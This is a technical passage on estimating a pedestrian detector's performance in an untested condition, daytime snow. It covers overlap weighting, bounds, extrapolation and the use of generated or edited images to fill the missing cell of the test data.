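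Trimming makes more sense when the question is whether snow matters at all. The 95% interval for the gap is 6.5 to 13.5 points on the night images, which is clearer evidence of an effect than the interval of 2.1 to 10.8 for the whole target mix. Crump and colleagues make a similar case for drug studies that ask whether a treatment harms any group of patients. They also choose the subset using only the conditions and the treatment, not the outcomes. The company should do the same, because otherwise it could keep trimming until it found the gap it wanted.

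#### Overlap weights

Overlap weights avoid a cutoff by giving less weight to strata in which one of the contexts is scarce. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, derive them from a general recipe. Let $f(x)$ be the distribution of conditions in the data and $e(x)$ the probability of snow under conditions $x$. The analyst chooses a function $h(x)$ that says how much those conditions should count, so the target population is $f(x)h(x)$. The weights that give both kinds of weather this mix are

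$$w_{\text{snow}}(x)=\frac{h(x)}{e(x)},\qquad w_{\text{clear}}(x)=\frac{h(x)}{1-e(x)}.$$

Setting $h(x)=1$ gives the mix of the whole test set. For overlap weights, $h(x)=e(x)(1-e(x))$, and the denominators cancel:

$$w_{\text{snow}}(x)=1-e(x),\qquad w_{\text{clear}}(x)=e(x).$$

Each image therefore counts in proportion to the probability that an image taken under the same conditions would show the other weather. No weight can exceed 1. With all four cells present, the weights are:

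| Stratum | Weight of a snow image | Weight of a clear image | Total for snow | Total for clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day | 0.986 | 0.014 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Night | 0.690 | 0.310 | 620.7 | 620.7 |

The totals match in each stratum, so the comparison is fair. Day has 98.6/719.3 = 13.7% of the weight and night has 86.3%. The gap is 0.137 × 5 + 0.863 × 10 = 9.3 points, whereas the standardised gap was 0.71 × 5 + 0.29 × 10 = 6.45 points.

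A stratum's total weight equals the number of snow images times the number of clear ones, divided by their sum. If every result has the same variance, this weight is proportional to the precision of the gap in that stratum. Overlap weighting therefore weights each gap by how precisely the company knows it. This is why, as Li and colleagues proved, it gives the smallest variance of any choice of $h$ when all results have equal variance. In the example, the standard error is 1.6 points.

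The detector and its four detection rates haven't changed, so the whole difference between 6.45 and 9.3 comes from the population. The new population depends on what the company filmed. If it had 1,000 images of daytime snow instead of 100, with the same detection rate, the overlap-weighted gap would be 7.1 points.

Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is often worth studying for its own sake. In medicine, it consists mostly of patients who might be given either treatment in practice, and these are the patients doctors need advice about. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, go further and see little value in estimates for patients who could never have had one of the treatments. Their example is the effect of breastfeeding on infants whose mothers can't breastfeed.

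That defence works for an infrared camera that never switches on by day, but not for the snow images. The company has no daytime snow images because of when it filmed. People still walk about in daytime snow, so the company would be leaving out pedestrians its detector will have to detect.

Overlap weights don't solve the problem of an empty cell either. If there is no daytime snow, $e(x)$ is zero by day, so every clear daytime image gets a weight of zero and the result is the night gap of 10 points. Trimming gives the same result but requires choosing a threshold.

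#### Shared distributions

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, apply a similar idea directly to the performance of models. They ask why a model does worse on new data than on its training distribution, for example why an employment model trained on West Virginia has an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The two populations can be compared only where both have cases, so the paper defines a shared distribution,

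$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of conditions in the two populations. It is large only where both are large.

In the snow example, the clear images are 78% day and 22% night ($p$), and the snow images are 10% day and 90% night ($q$). The shared distribution is 33% day and 67% night, which gives a gap of 8.3 points. The overlap weights give 9.3 points because they also depend on the numbers of snow and clear images, whereas $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1 regardless of those numbers. The two methods would agree if there were equal numbers of snow and clear images.

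The shared distribution splits the raw gap of 19.7 points into three parts, which add up to the total apart from rounding. Moving from the clear images' mix to the shared one raises the miss rate in clear weather by 6.7 points. Changing the weather to snow while keeping the shared mix adds 8.3 points, and moving to the snow images' own mix adds another 4.6. In Cai and colleagues' setting, a large third part is a reason to collect more examples of the kinds that were rare or unseen in training, while a large second part suggests that the relation between the inputs and the right answer has changed. Pfohl and colleagues built their controlled evaluation on this approach.

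Another definition keeps every condition for which the smaller of $p$ and $q$ is at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the larger, and weights each one by $p+q$. For the snow images, $\epsilon=0.1$ keeps both strata and gives a gap of 7.8 points, while $\epsilon=0.2$ drops the day stratum and gives a gap of 10 points. Cai and colleagues prefer the smooth version partly because the choice of $\epsilon$ is arbitrary. In their experiments, the choice of definition made little difference to the conclusions.

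| Population compared | Share of day | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole test set | 71% | 6.45 points | 2.2 |
| Shared distribution | 33% | 8.3 points | 1.5 |
| Overlap weights | 14% | 9.3 points | 1.6 |
| Snow images' own mix | 10% | 9.5 points | 1.6 |
| Night only | 0% | 10 points | 1.8 |

All five rows use the same four cells. Overlap weights are the most precise only if every result has the same variance. Here the results vary less by day than at night, so the shared distribution is slightly more precise. If a report gives one of these gaps without the share of day in its population, the reader can't tell whether a different figure elsewhere reflects a different detector or a different mix of day and night.

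#### An evaluation with chart images

Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, used overlap weights to check an evaluation of seven vision-language models, including GPT-5.3. The images were candlestick charts, which show how a price moved over time. The evaluation tested whether the models respond to specific patterns at the end of a chart or merely extrapolate the past trend. Wang inserted such patterns into charts and paired each edited chart with a version that lacked the relevant detail.

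The models did no better than chance. But the edited charts came from a different mix of backgrounds than the ordinary ones, and a classifier could tell the two sets apart with an AUC of 0.93, so the models might have been reacting to signs that the charts were artificial. Wang estimated each chart's probability $e$ of belonging to the edited set from its recorded background features and gave each pair a weight of $1-e$, so pairs with ordinary-looking backgrounds counted most. For most models, this weighting reduced 351 pairs to an effective sample size of 208.

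| Measure, range over seven models | Unweighted | Overlap-weighted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moved the right way within a pair | 0.43–0.51 | 0.41–0.51 |
| AUC over all edited charts | 0.47–0.52 | 0.31–0.34 |

Chance is 0.5 for both measures. Wang concludes that the finding is stable because the models still fail to recognize the patterns. That is fair for the within-pair comparisons, but the AUC changed a lot. Before weighting, the models ranked the charts at about chance level. After weighting, they tended to rank them in the wrong order, and all seven 95% intervals were below 0.5.

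One possible reason is that both charts in a pair have nearly the same past trend, while the AUC compares charts with different trends. If the trend pointed away from the right answer more often among the ordinary-looking charts, a model that follows trends would get a lower AUC without doing any worse within pairs. The paper doesn't test this, but it does say that the weights only change the population and can't remove any artifacts still in its charts.

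### Reporting bounds

A company that needs a figure for the whole target mix can report the lowest and highest values that its data allow. The standardised rate has a part that the data determine and a part that they don't:

$$\underbrace{0.29\times 70\%}_{\text{night: }20.3\%}+\underbrace{0.71\times a}_{\text{day: unknown}}.$$

The missing rate $a$ must lie between 0 and 100%, so the standardised rate in snow lies between 20.3% and 91.3%. These limits, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, require no assumption about daytime snow.

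The width of the range is the empty cell's share of the target mix, so another 100,000 images of snow at night wouldn't narrow it. That share varies between users. For the delivery company, which does 90% of its driving by day, the bounds are 7% and 97%. For a snow-clearing firm that does 90% of its work at night, they are 63% and 73%, which may be good enough.

Assumptions that many people would accept can narrow the range considerably. Suppose daytime snow is no harder for the detector than snow at night and no easier than a clear day. Then $a$ lies between 70% and 95%, and the standardised rate lies between 70.0% and 87.8%, so the gap with clear weather is between 2.9 and 20.7 points. The 2.9-point gap comes entirely from images taken at night, because the assumption allows snow to have no effect by day.

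Bounds also have sampling error. The lower bound of 70.0% depends only on the night rate, so its 95% interval extends about 3 points either way.

#### Smoothness

Assuming that performance changes gradually as conditions change is another way to narrow the range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, developed this approach for situations in which the old rule never took the action of interest. They assume that the average result $\mu$ satisfies

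$$|\mu(x_1)-\mu(x_2)|\le L\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ measures how different two sets of conditions are and $L$ limits how fast the result can change. Each place $x_i$ with data then limits the result at a place $x$ without data:

$$\max_i\,[\mu(x_i)-L\,d(x_i,x)]\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\min_i\,[\mu(x_i)+L\,d(x_i,x)].$$

The bounds widen with distance from the data. Suppose the company's brightest snow images were taken at dusk, the model's detection rate on them is 80%, and the company assumes that each doubling of the light changes the rate by at most 2 percentage points. The rate would then be between 70% and 90% on an overcast day five doublings brighter than dusk, and between 60% and 100% on a sunny day ten doublings brighter than dusk.

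In the original example there are only two strata, so $L$ is just the largest difference the company will allow between day and night in snow:

| Largest difference allowed | Snow by day | Standardised rate in snow |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 60–80% | 62.9–77.1% |
| 15 points | 55–85% | 59.4–80.7% |
| 20 points | 50–90% | 55.8–84.2% |
| 30 points | 40–100% | 48.7–91.3% |

Khan and colleagues recommend varying $L$ to see how much the conclusion depends on it. For example, if the company needs a standardised rate of at least 60%, the detector passes as long as its day and night rates in snow differ by no more than 14 points.

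The data don't determine $L$ for the empty cell. The 15-point difference between day and night in clear weather is too small. In the full data, the day-night difference in snow was 20 points, and the range for 15 points excludes both the observed 90% and the standardised rate of 84.2%. The choice of $d$ is just as important, and Khan and colleagues say it has to come from knowledge of the subject. A camera might respond to a doubling of light in much the same way at any level, or it might work well until the snow becomes too bright for it.

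In two partly simulated examples, the bounds contained the true value and were narrower than bounds computed without assuming smoothness. The method doesn't require a correct outcome model, but it gives a range instead of a single estimate, and its users have to defend a value of $L$.

### Extrapolating from the other cells

Extrapolation gives a single figure by assuming how the effects of snow and darkness combine. If the effects are additive on the detection-rate scale, snow lowers the rate by 10 points during the day, as it does at night. The missing cell is then 85% again, and the standardised rate in snow is 80.7%.

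Effects can also add up in log-odds, as in logistic regression. The odds are the number of pedestrians found for each one missed. At night they fall from 80/20 = 4 in clear weather to 70/30 = 2.33 in snow, a factor of 0.583. On a clear day they are 95/5 = 19, so on a snowy day they would be 19 × 0.583 = 11.1. That would give a detection rate of 91.7% on snowy days and a standardised rate of 85.4%.

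| Assumption | Snow by day | Standardised rate in snow | Gap with clear weather |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effects add in detection rates | 85.0% | 80.7% | 10.0 points |
| Effects add in log-odds | 91.7% | 85.4% | 5.2 points |

The choice of scale nearly halves the apparent effect of snow, and there are no data to guide that choice. Each model fits three numbers (a starting level, an effect of snow and an effect of darkness) to three cells, so both match the test results perfectly.

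An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this problem. If the company assumes that effects add on the detection-rate scale, the standard error for snow by day is 1.8 points and the 95% interval is 81.5% to 88.5%, which excludes the other model's prediction. Even the 100 daytime snow images in the original example would not be enough to choose between the models, since their Wilson interval of 82.6% to 94.5% includes both predictions.

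Results from another kind of weather might provide some evidence about which scale to use. Suppose the detector finds 75% of pedestrians in rain at night and 93% in rain by day. If the company hides the daytime result and predicts it from the other cells, it gets 90% by adding effects in detection rates and 93.4% by adding them in log-odds. It would then have some reason to use log-odds for snow too, as long as snow affects the detector in roughly the way rain does.

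Tamano tries to reduce dependence on the outcome model by using conditions recorded earlier. For the detector, the company could calculate the weights from the hour at which each drive began. Drives that began in the afternoon might include snow after dark, so there could be overlap in starting times even though there is none in daylight. This removes the bias if, among drives with the same starting time, the outcome model's error in snow is the same by day as at night. But without daytime snow images, the company can't check that either.

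#### Why a detector may follow neither rule

Both rules assume that snow and darkness affect the detector in a regular way, but training without daytime snow wouldn't have required this. In the training images, falling snow may have appeared only as bright flecks in the headlights. The detector could have learned to ignore bright flecks against a dark background, which wouldn't help with gray flakes against a pale sky. Its rate in daytime snow might then be 60%, far below either prediction. Or snow might lower the rate at night only because it reflects the headlights, in which case the rate in daytime snow could be close to 95%.

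Wang proves a result about charts that shows why ordinary test data can't distinguish such cases. In real markets, certain patterns nearly always occur at the end of a trend. A model that reads the patterns and a model that only follows the trend therefore give the same answers, except on the few charts where pattern and trend come apart. If that happens with probability $\varepsilon$ and the test has $m$ charts, then for some pairs of models any way of telling them apart has an error rate of at least

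$$\tfrac12(1-m\varepsilon)$$

for one of the two. With 100 charts and $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 1,000, this is 45%. If pattern and trend never come apart, it is 50%, no better than guessing. Snow and darkness never come apart when all the snow images are from the night. A detector could have learned to cope with snow, or only with snow in the dark, and its test results would be the same.

Two studies give some reason to expect a result below both predictions. Qu and Xie found that CLIP recognized common objects less often when they appeared in unusual pairs, and Achara and colleagues' models did worse on pairings that were rare in training. Both studies concern objects and backgrounds, so they are only indirect evidence about weather and light. But they cast doubt on the assumption behind the narrower bounds, that daytime snow is no harder than snow at night. If the true rate in daytime snow were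 60%, the standardised rate would be 62.9%, well below the supposed minimum of 70%.

### Choosing by the decision at hand

The company should decide how it will use the estimate before choosing a method, because a lack of test images for a context may undermine some decisions without affecting others.

1. **Check whether the decision involves the missing combination.** If the detector will be used only at night, the company can drop the day and lose nothing. It should state the restriction next to the figure, so that nobody later applies it to daytime use.

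2. **If the question is whether snow has any effect, compare where both kinds of weather occur.** Trimming or overlap weights give a more precise answer than the standardised gap. An engineer deciding whether to look into snow at all doesn't need the rate for the whole target mix.

3. **If the detector must meet a minimum, start with the bounds that assume nothing.** A required standardised rate of 92% rules the detector out at once, because even a perfect result in daytime snow would give only 91.3%. A requirement of 65% needs an assumption. The detector passes if daytime snow is no harder than snow at night, and the company should put that condition in writing and ask someone who knows the cameras whether it is plausible. With a requirement of 80%, the same assumption leaves the matter open. Both extrapolations would pass the detector, but that is a weak basis for a decision about safety.

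4. **If a wrong figure would be cheap, extrapolate on more than one scale.** A rough estimate of 81–85% is good enough for deciding which of ten contexts to film first. The company should give both figures and leave out the narrow confidence interval that either model would produce.

5. **If the decision changes within the range of plausible assumptions, get images of the missing cell.** Even a few can help. If the detector missed 10 of the first 20 pedestrians in daytime snow, the Wilson interval would be 30% to 70%, and the company could reject both extrapolations.

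## Collecting, editing or generating the missing images

The company still has no images of daytime snow. It can film in daytime snow, stage scenes for the camera, add snow to photographs it already has, or produce whole images with a simulator or a generative model. If it can do none of these, it can only put bounds on the model's performance in those conditions.

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism | What stays the same when snow replaces clear weather |
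|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | High | Low | Full | The camera, and the route if the company repeats it |
| Staged photographs | High for weather, moderate for objects | High | High, but people are posing | The camera, the place and the people |
| Edits of real photographs | Low | High | Varies with the editor | Everything the editor leaves alone |
| Simulator or generative model | Very low per image once it works | Nearly complete in a simulator, partial in a generative model | Varies, and is hard to judge | The whole scene in a simulator, little more than the description in a generative model |

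The last column determines what a difference in detection rate means.

**Targeted collection.** The company can follow the weather forecast and send its cars out when it snows during the day. The images show everything that comes with such weather, including thicker coats and emptier streets, so they are suitable for predicting performance in it. They don't isolate the effect of the snow, because the clear-weather images show different people in different places, and stratifying removes only the differences the company has recorded. The company should also spread the filming over many drives. If results within a drive have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, 100 images from ten drives give about as much information as 27 independent ones, while 100 images from 50 drives give about as much as 77.

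**Staged photographs.** The company could ask the same volunteers to walk the same route past the same camera before and after a snowfall. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes moving the camera or the objects as the physical form of an intervention, because it breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings. For the ObjectNet dataset, people did this by photographing household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. Leading models did about 40% worse on it than on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. ObjectNet changed several conditions at once, so nobody can attribute the drop to any one of them.

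Suppose an editing program adds snow to 500 clear daytime photographs, each showing one pedestrian. The detector finds 475 of the pedestrians before the edit and 450 afterwards, missing 30 it had found and finding 5 it had missed. Detection falls by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The standard error would be 1.7 points with two unrelated sets of 500 photographs, so using the same photographs twice improves precision about as much as doubling the size of both sets. But the people in the edited photographs still wear what they wore in clear weather, and the camera's exposure still suits a clear sky. The comparison therefore measures the direct effect of visible snow but not its effects through clothing, behavior and exposure.

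A simulator can render the same scene with and without snow, and it records every pedestrian's exact position. However, someone has to build a 3D model of every object, and snow is very hard to model with traditional rendering (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025, *CNS-Bench*). A generative model needs only a text description, but adding "in snow" to the text may also change the person, the street and the viewpoint. Generated images are therefore better for comparing two detectors on the same pictures than for measuring the effect of snow.

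### PromptAttack

PromptAttack is an early method of testing image classifiers on generated pictures of rare subgroups. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, designed it for subgroups that may not appear in any labeled collection. It works as follows:

1. People who know the application list the conditions that matter, such as viewpoint, size, color, weather and background, and the values each can take.
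2. Combinatorial testing selects some of the possible combinations. With a setting of three, every combination of values for any three conditions appears at least once.
3. Each selected combination fills the blanks in a sentence, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest."
4. Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images, produces 16 images for each sentence.
5. The tested classifier assigns probabilities to the images. PromptAttack ranks the subgroups by the median probability of the right class, or of a particular wrong one. Unlike the mean, the median isn't affected much by a few badly generated images.

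In the main experiment, the second step reduced 18,720 subgroups to 1,230, which meant about 20,000 images instead of 300,000.

#### The controlled check

Metzen and colleagues tested PromptAttack on weaknesses they had planted, because a classifier's real weaknesses are never fully known. They used CLIP to distinguish cars from trucks and altered its decision rule so that it tended to classify cars as trucks when they had a particular color, background and body type. They did this for 20 of the 100 possible combinations. With at least 16 images per subgroup, PromptAttack ranked the planted weakness at or very near the top.

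Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than two newer versions, which Metzen and colleagues attribute to its following the text more faithfully. The check may have been fairly easy, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP to interpret its text. The generator and the altered classifier therefore associated "a red car" with similar images, which wouldn't be true of most tested models.

They also checked whether the images covered all the subgroups. When they asked only for "an image of a car," the rarest of the 100 combinations made up less than 0.01% of 40,000 images. When they named each combination equally often in the prompts, each made up at least 0.5%. CLIP classified about 89% of the images as showing the requested combination.

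#### Minivans and snowplows

Metzen and colleagues then looked for minivans that ImageNet classifiers mistake for other vehicles. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of the generated images of a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, did so for only 1% of the same images. A third network, ViT-B/16, was wrong on 300 of 1,000 images. Changing the size, color, weather or background alone had not caused it to fail, so a test that changes only one condition at a time would have missed this weakness.

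Metzen and colleagues take ConvNeXt-B's success as indirect evidence that the images really show minivans. They also used CLIP to search a large web collection for real photographs that matched the description, and chose 16 by hand. Depending on the model, six to eight of these were mistaken for snowplows.

This confirms that the weakness exists in real photographs, but the error rates are very different. ConvNeXt-B was wrong on 1% of the generated images and on six of the 16 real ones (Wilson interval 18% to 61%). The 16 photographs were not a random sample, so they don't give a reliable rate either. But anyone relying on the generated images would have concluded that ConvNeXt-B had almost no problem with orange minivans.

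### Changing one factor at a time

Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench, which covers 14 changes, including heavy snow, rain and fog, for 100 ImageNet classes. For each class and change, they trained a small add-on to Stable Diffusion that adjusts the strength of the change. They left the add-on off during the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout forms, so the object keeps roughly the same shape and position as the snow gets heavier. After filtering, they had 192,168 images, on which they tested more than 40 classifiers.

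The slider can be used to find a classifier's failure point on an image, the lowest setting at which it gives a wrong answer. For snow, failures increased gradually with severity, whereas for cartoon style many occurred at about the same setting. The ranking of the classifiers also sometimes changed with severity. A single detection rate for generated snow therefore depends on how much snow the company asked for, so the target mix should include the amount of snow.

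Overall, the increase in errors varied a lot among networks of similar size with the same training data. VMamba scored 0.574 and a standard vision transformer scored 0.926, on a scale where AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 1.

#### COVAR

*Concept Regions Matter* introduced the COVAR benchmark, which covers more kinds of change. It starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model put the object from each photograph into 20 kinds of background, such as a beach or a kitchen, producing 33,000 images. Each of these was then altered in 11 separate ways: four sizes, two viewpoints, two flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation. The complete set has 396,000 images.

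The paper tested 18 variants of CLIP and related models on it. Averaging the published accuracies over the 18 gives the following:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New background only | 59.0% | 47.9% | 65.2% |
| New background, cropped | 59.9% | 48.3% | 65.7% |
| New background, mirrored | 58.5% | 48.0% | 65.4% |
| New background, object shifted | 58.4% | 46.0% | 65.5% |
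| New background, rotated | 51.3% | 30.1% | 61.7% |
| New background, upside down | 43.2% | 26.8% | 55.0% |
| New background, different size | 31.1% | 22.1% | 39.3% |
| New background, different viewpoint | 29.7% | 21.8% | 36.7% |

Every later row differs from the first by one factor, so the background can't explain the differences between rows. Changes in size and viewpoint roughly halved accuracy, even for the largest models.

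The paper also estimated why the models failed. It hid groups of similar image patches from each model, measured how much this weakened the match between the image and the predicted label, and checked whether the influential patches lay on the object or the background. With new backgrounds alone, the background accounted for 14–36% of the errors, depending on the model. The range rose to 28–51% when the object's size changed. It hardly changed with a new viewpoint, so those errors seem to have more to do with recognizing the object itself.

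The effect of the new backgrounds is harder to interpret. One CLIP model's accuracy was an average of 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It barely fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. If the editor also altered the object, part of that fall is due to the altered object rather than the new background. The same concern applies to the viewpoint row, because a model has to generate sides of the object that the photograph didn't show. Mirroring avoids this problem because it only rearranges the existing pixels.

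### Failures that come from the generator

An evaluator can estimate how much of a performance drop comes from the image editor itself by having the editor process the same photographs without changing the context. If the detector loses 5 points when the editor adds snow and 2 points when the editor only reproduces the scene, the snow accounts for only about 3 of the 5 points.

Fully generated images need the same control, so generated snow should be compared with generated clear weather, not with real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues found that, even without any snow or fog, a standard classifier's accuracy depended on the generator. It was right on 68% of ImageNet-class pictures that Stable Diffusion made from a plain description, and on 74% after they adapted the generator to resemble ImageNet more closely. They warn that even with this control, a failure may not come from the intended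 change alone, because the generator has learned what else usually appears with that change.

A generated image may also lack the object it was meant to show. If 5% of the images contain no visible pedestrian, a perfect detector can find only 95% of the supposed pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that if most images in a subgroup show the wrong thing, their method could report a weakness that doesn't exist.

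#### Combinations the generator can't draw

Generators learn from the same sort of lopsided data as the models they are used to test. Mao and colleagues observed that simply sampling from a generator reproduces the associations in its training data. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in newer models, which tend to draw an object with its common attributes when the prompt asks for unusual ones, as in "a shrimp made of steel."

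Their remedy is to run the generator on both the rare description and a common one, such as "an octopus" for "a hairy octopus." At each step, they add a multiple of the difference between the two predictions,

$$s_{\text{rare}}\bigl(\epsilon(p_{\text{rare}})-\epsilon(p_{\text{common}})\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise the model predicts it should remove from the image. This strengthens the unusual attribute. For an evaluation, however, someone would have to choose $s_{\text{rare}}$, and a larger value might produce more snow than ever falls on a real street.

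Better generators still make mistakes that matter for testing. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Image, one of the strongest models tested, made nine counting errors, seven errors in spatial relations and 12 errors in geometry over 48 prompts. If the company asks for two pedestrians but gets three, labels taken from the prompt will be wrong.

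A cell that is empty in the company's data may still be common elsewhere. The web has many photographs of daytime snow, so a generator can probably draw it fairly well. A wheelchair user in sleet at dusk would be a harder test. If the generator can't draw such a person at all, as Metzen and colleagues note for marginalized groups, the evaluation won't reveal any of the vision model's failures in that cell.

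#### Filters that remove the hard images

Evaluators often use CLIP to discard generated images that don't seem to show the right object. When Dünkel and colleagues checked this filter against labels made by hand, it removed 90% of the bad images, but also 36% of the good ones. Their own filter combines CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and compares each image with its unchanged version. It removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the good ones.

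The good images that the CLIP filter removed tended to be hard ones, which made the tested classifier seem more accurate than it was. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 800 of 1,000 good images, or 80%. A filter removes 360 of the images, including 150 of the 200 in which the detector missed the person. The detector then succeeds on 590 of the remaining 640, or 92%. If the filter removed only 120 images, with the same share of misses, the figure would be 83%.

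The problem is worst when the filter resembles the tested model, since both tend to fail on the same images. A CLIP model, for example, has an unfair advantage on images filtered by CLIP. Checking a random sample of the discarded images by hand would show how many were good and whether the detector did worse on those than on the images that were kept.

### Checks against real photographs

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs with weather labels. They trained a classifier on OOD-CV's training images and tested it on both. Its accuracy stayed around 95% for mild generated weather and fell from a slider setting of 2 onwards, most in fog, but it remained higher than on the real photographs.

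They suspect that the real photographs are harder for reasons other than weather, such as image quality and size, and offer some evidence for this. The generated weather may also be too easy. Both explanations could be true, but either way, the forecast from the generated images was too optimistic for these photographs.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined a much simpler kind of edit, in which a program adds effects such as snow or fog to ordinary images. They tested many segmentation models on altered street scenes and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in bad conditions. Then they calculated how closely the models' scores on the two sets were correlated:

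| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Average of 15 effects | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |

A correlation across models shows that those that do well on artificial snow also tend to do well in real snow, but not how well any of them does. If every model scored 20 points higher on artificial snow than on real snow, the correlation would be perfect. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that artificial effects are a reliable proxy overall, and even that there is no need to photograph the real conditions.

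Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The correlations may therefore arise partly because some models cope better with any kind of image damage. They may be good enough for choosing between detectors, but not for estimating the detection rate in daytime snow.

### Correcting the generated results

Suppose the company generates 1,000 images of snow at night and 1,000 of snow by day. The detector finds 78% of the pedestrians in the night images, compared with 70% in the real ones, so the generated images are 8 points too easy. In the daytime images, it finds 96%. If the eight-point error carries over from night to day, the corrected rate is

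$$96\%-(78\%-70\%)=88\%.$$

With the target mix, the standardised rate in snow is 0.71 × 88% + 0.29 × 70% = 82.8%. Without the correction it would be 88.5%.

The corrected daytime rate has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of 84% to 92%, but this interval covers only sampling error. The company would need real images of daytime snow to test the assumption that the error carries over, and those images would make the assumption unnecessary.

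It can at least check whether the error is the same in the other cells. Suppose it also generates clear-weather images, and the detector finds 86% of the pedestrians in them at night and 97% by day, compared with 80% and 95% in the real images. The error is then 6 points on clear nights and only 2 points on clear days. The error seems to be smaller when the detection rate is close to 100%, so subtracting 8 points from 96% may be too much.

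Assuming that the error is constant in log-odds fits the data better. To convert the odds from generated images into the odds from real ones, the company would multiply by 0.66 for snow at night, 0.65 for clear nights and 0.59 for clear days. Applying the factor for snow at night to the generated daytime images gives an estimate of 94%.

| Assumption about the error in daytime snow | Snow by day | Standardised rate in snow |
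|---|---:|---:|
| No error | 96.0% | 88.5% |
| Same number of points as in snow at night | 88.0% | 82.8% |
| Average number of points in the other three cells | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Same factor in log-odds as in snow at night | 94.0% | 87.1% |

In the original example, the real rate was 90%. The log-odds correction fits the three known cells best, but its estimate for the fourth is off by 4 percentage points, and the company would have no way to detect this error.

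#### Learning the error from other tasks

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, set out what one must assume for such a correction to be valid. They consider an evaluator who has only synthetic data for the task of interest but both real and synthetic data for $T$ similar tasks. For the company, the tasks would be cells. In each of the other cells, it calculates the error $\Delta_j$, which is the real rate minus the generated one, and sorts these errors from lowest to highest. If $\tilde a$ is the generated rate in the empty cell, the simplest version of the interval runs from

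$$\tilde a+\Delta_{(k_L)}\quad\text{to}\quad \tilde a+\Delta_{(k_U)},$$

where

$$k_L=\left\lfloor (T+1)\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right\rfloor,\qquad k_U=\left\lceil (T+1)\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)\right\rceil.$$

For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05. The interval is meant to contain the rate the company would have measured on a real test sample. A slightly longer calculation gives an interval for the true rate.

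This works if the cells are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change the joint distribution of their errors. The empty cell's error is then equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. With 39 other cells, the 95% interval uses the lowest and highest errors, but with fewer it has no finite limits. The company has three other cells, so by this method it can say only that the rate is between 0 and 100%.

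Tan and Zrnic tried the full method on a US election survey, using a language model to imitate the respondents. They learned the model's errors from 33 tasks in an earlier survey and aimed for intervals that covered the truth 85% of the time. Intervals based on the imitated answers alone were far too narrow and usually missed the truth, while the corrected intervals were wider and reached the intended coverage.

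Exchangeability is easier to defend for successive surveys than for an empty cell. If a cell is empty because the combination is rare, the generator's training data may also contain few examples of it, so its error there may well be unusually large. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the tasks become less alike, and their method can give similar tasks more weight. But the company would still need to know how much the empty cell's error differs from the others.

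Results with other synthetic data also suggest that errors can vary widely between classes. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) studied prediction sets, which are lists of possible classes meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. When calibrated only on synthetic data, the lists included the right class 99.9% of the time for barracoutas, a kind of fish, but 0.1% of the time for admiral butterflies. With real data, the figures were 95.3% and 93.6%. Checking the synthetic data only on barracoutas would not have revealed how badly it worked for butterflies.

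### Prediction-powered inference

If the company can get some real images of daytime snow, it can measure the error in that cell instead of using the error from another cell. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of real results with a large set of predicted ones. Correcting the detector's confidences with 100 labels, as described earlier, was an example.

With a simulator, the company would film $n$ daytime snow scenes and rebuild each one in the simulator. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the detector finds the pedestrian in the real version of scene $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f_i$ be the same for the simulated version. The company also simulates $N$ further scenes, with results $\tilde f_j$. The estimate is

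$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-f_i).$$

Suppose the detector finds 95.5% of the pedestrians in 10,000 simulated scenes. In the 100 scenes that have both a real and a simulated version, it finds 90% of the pedestrians in the real versions and 96% in the simulated ones. Subtracting this 6-point gap from 95.5% gives an estimate of 89.5%. Pooling the 100 real scenes with the 10,000 simulated ones would instead give 95.4%, and simulating more scenes would not remove that error.

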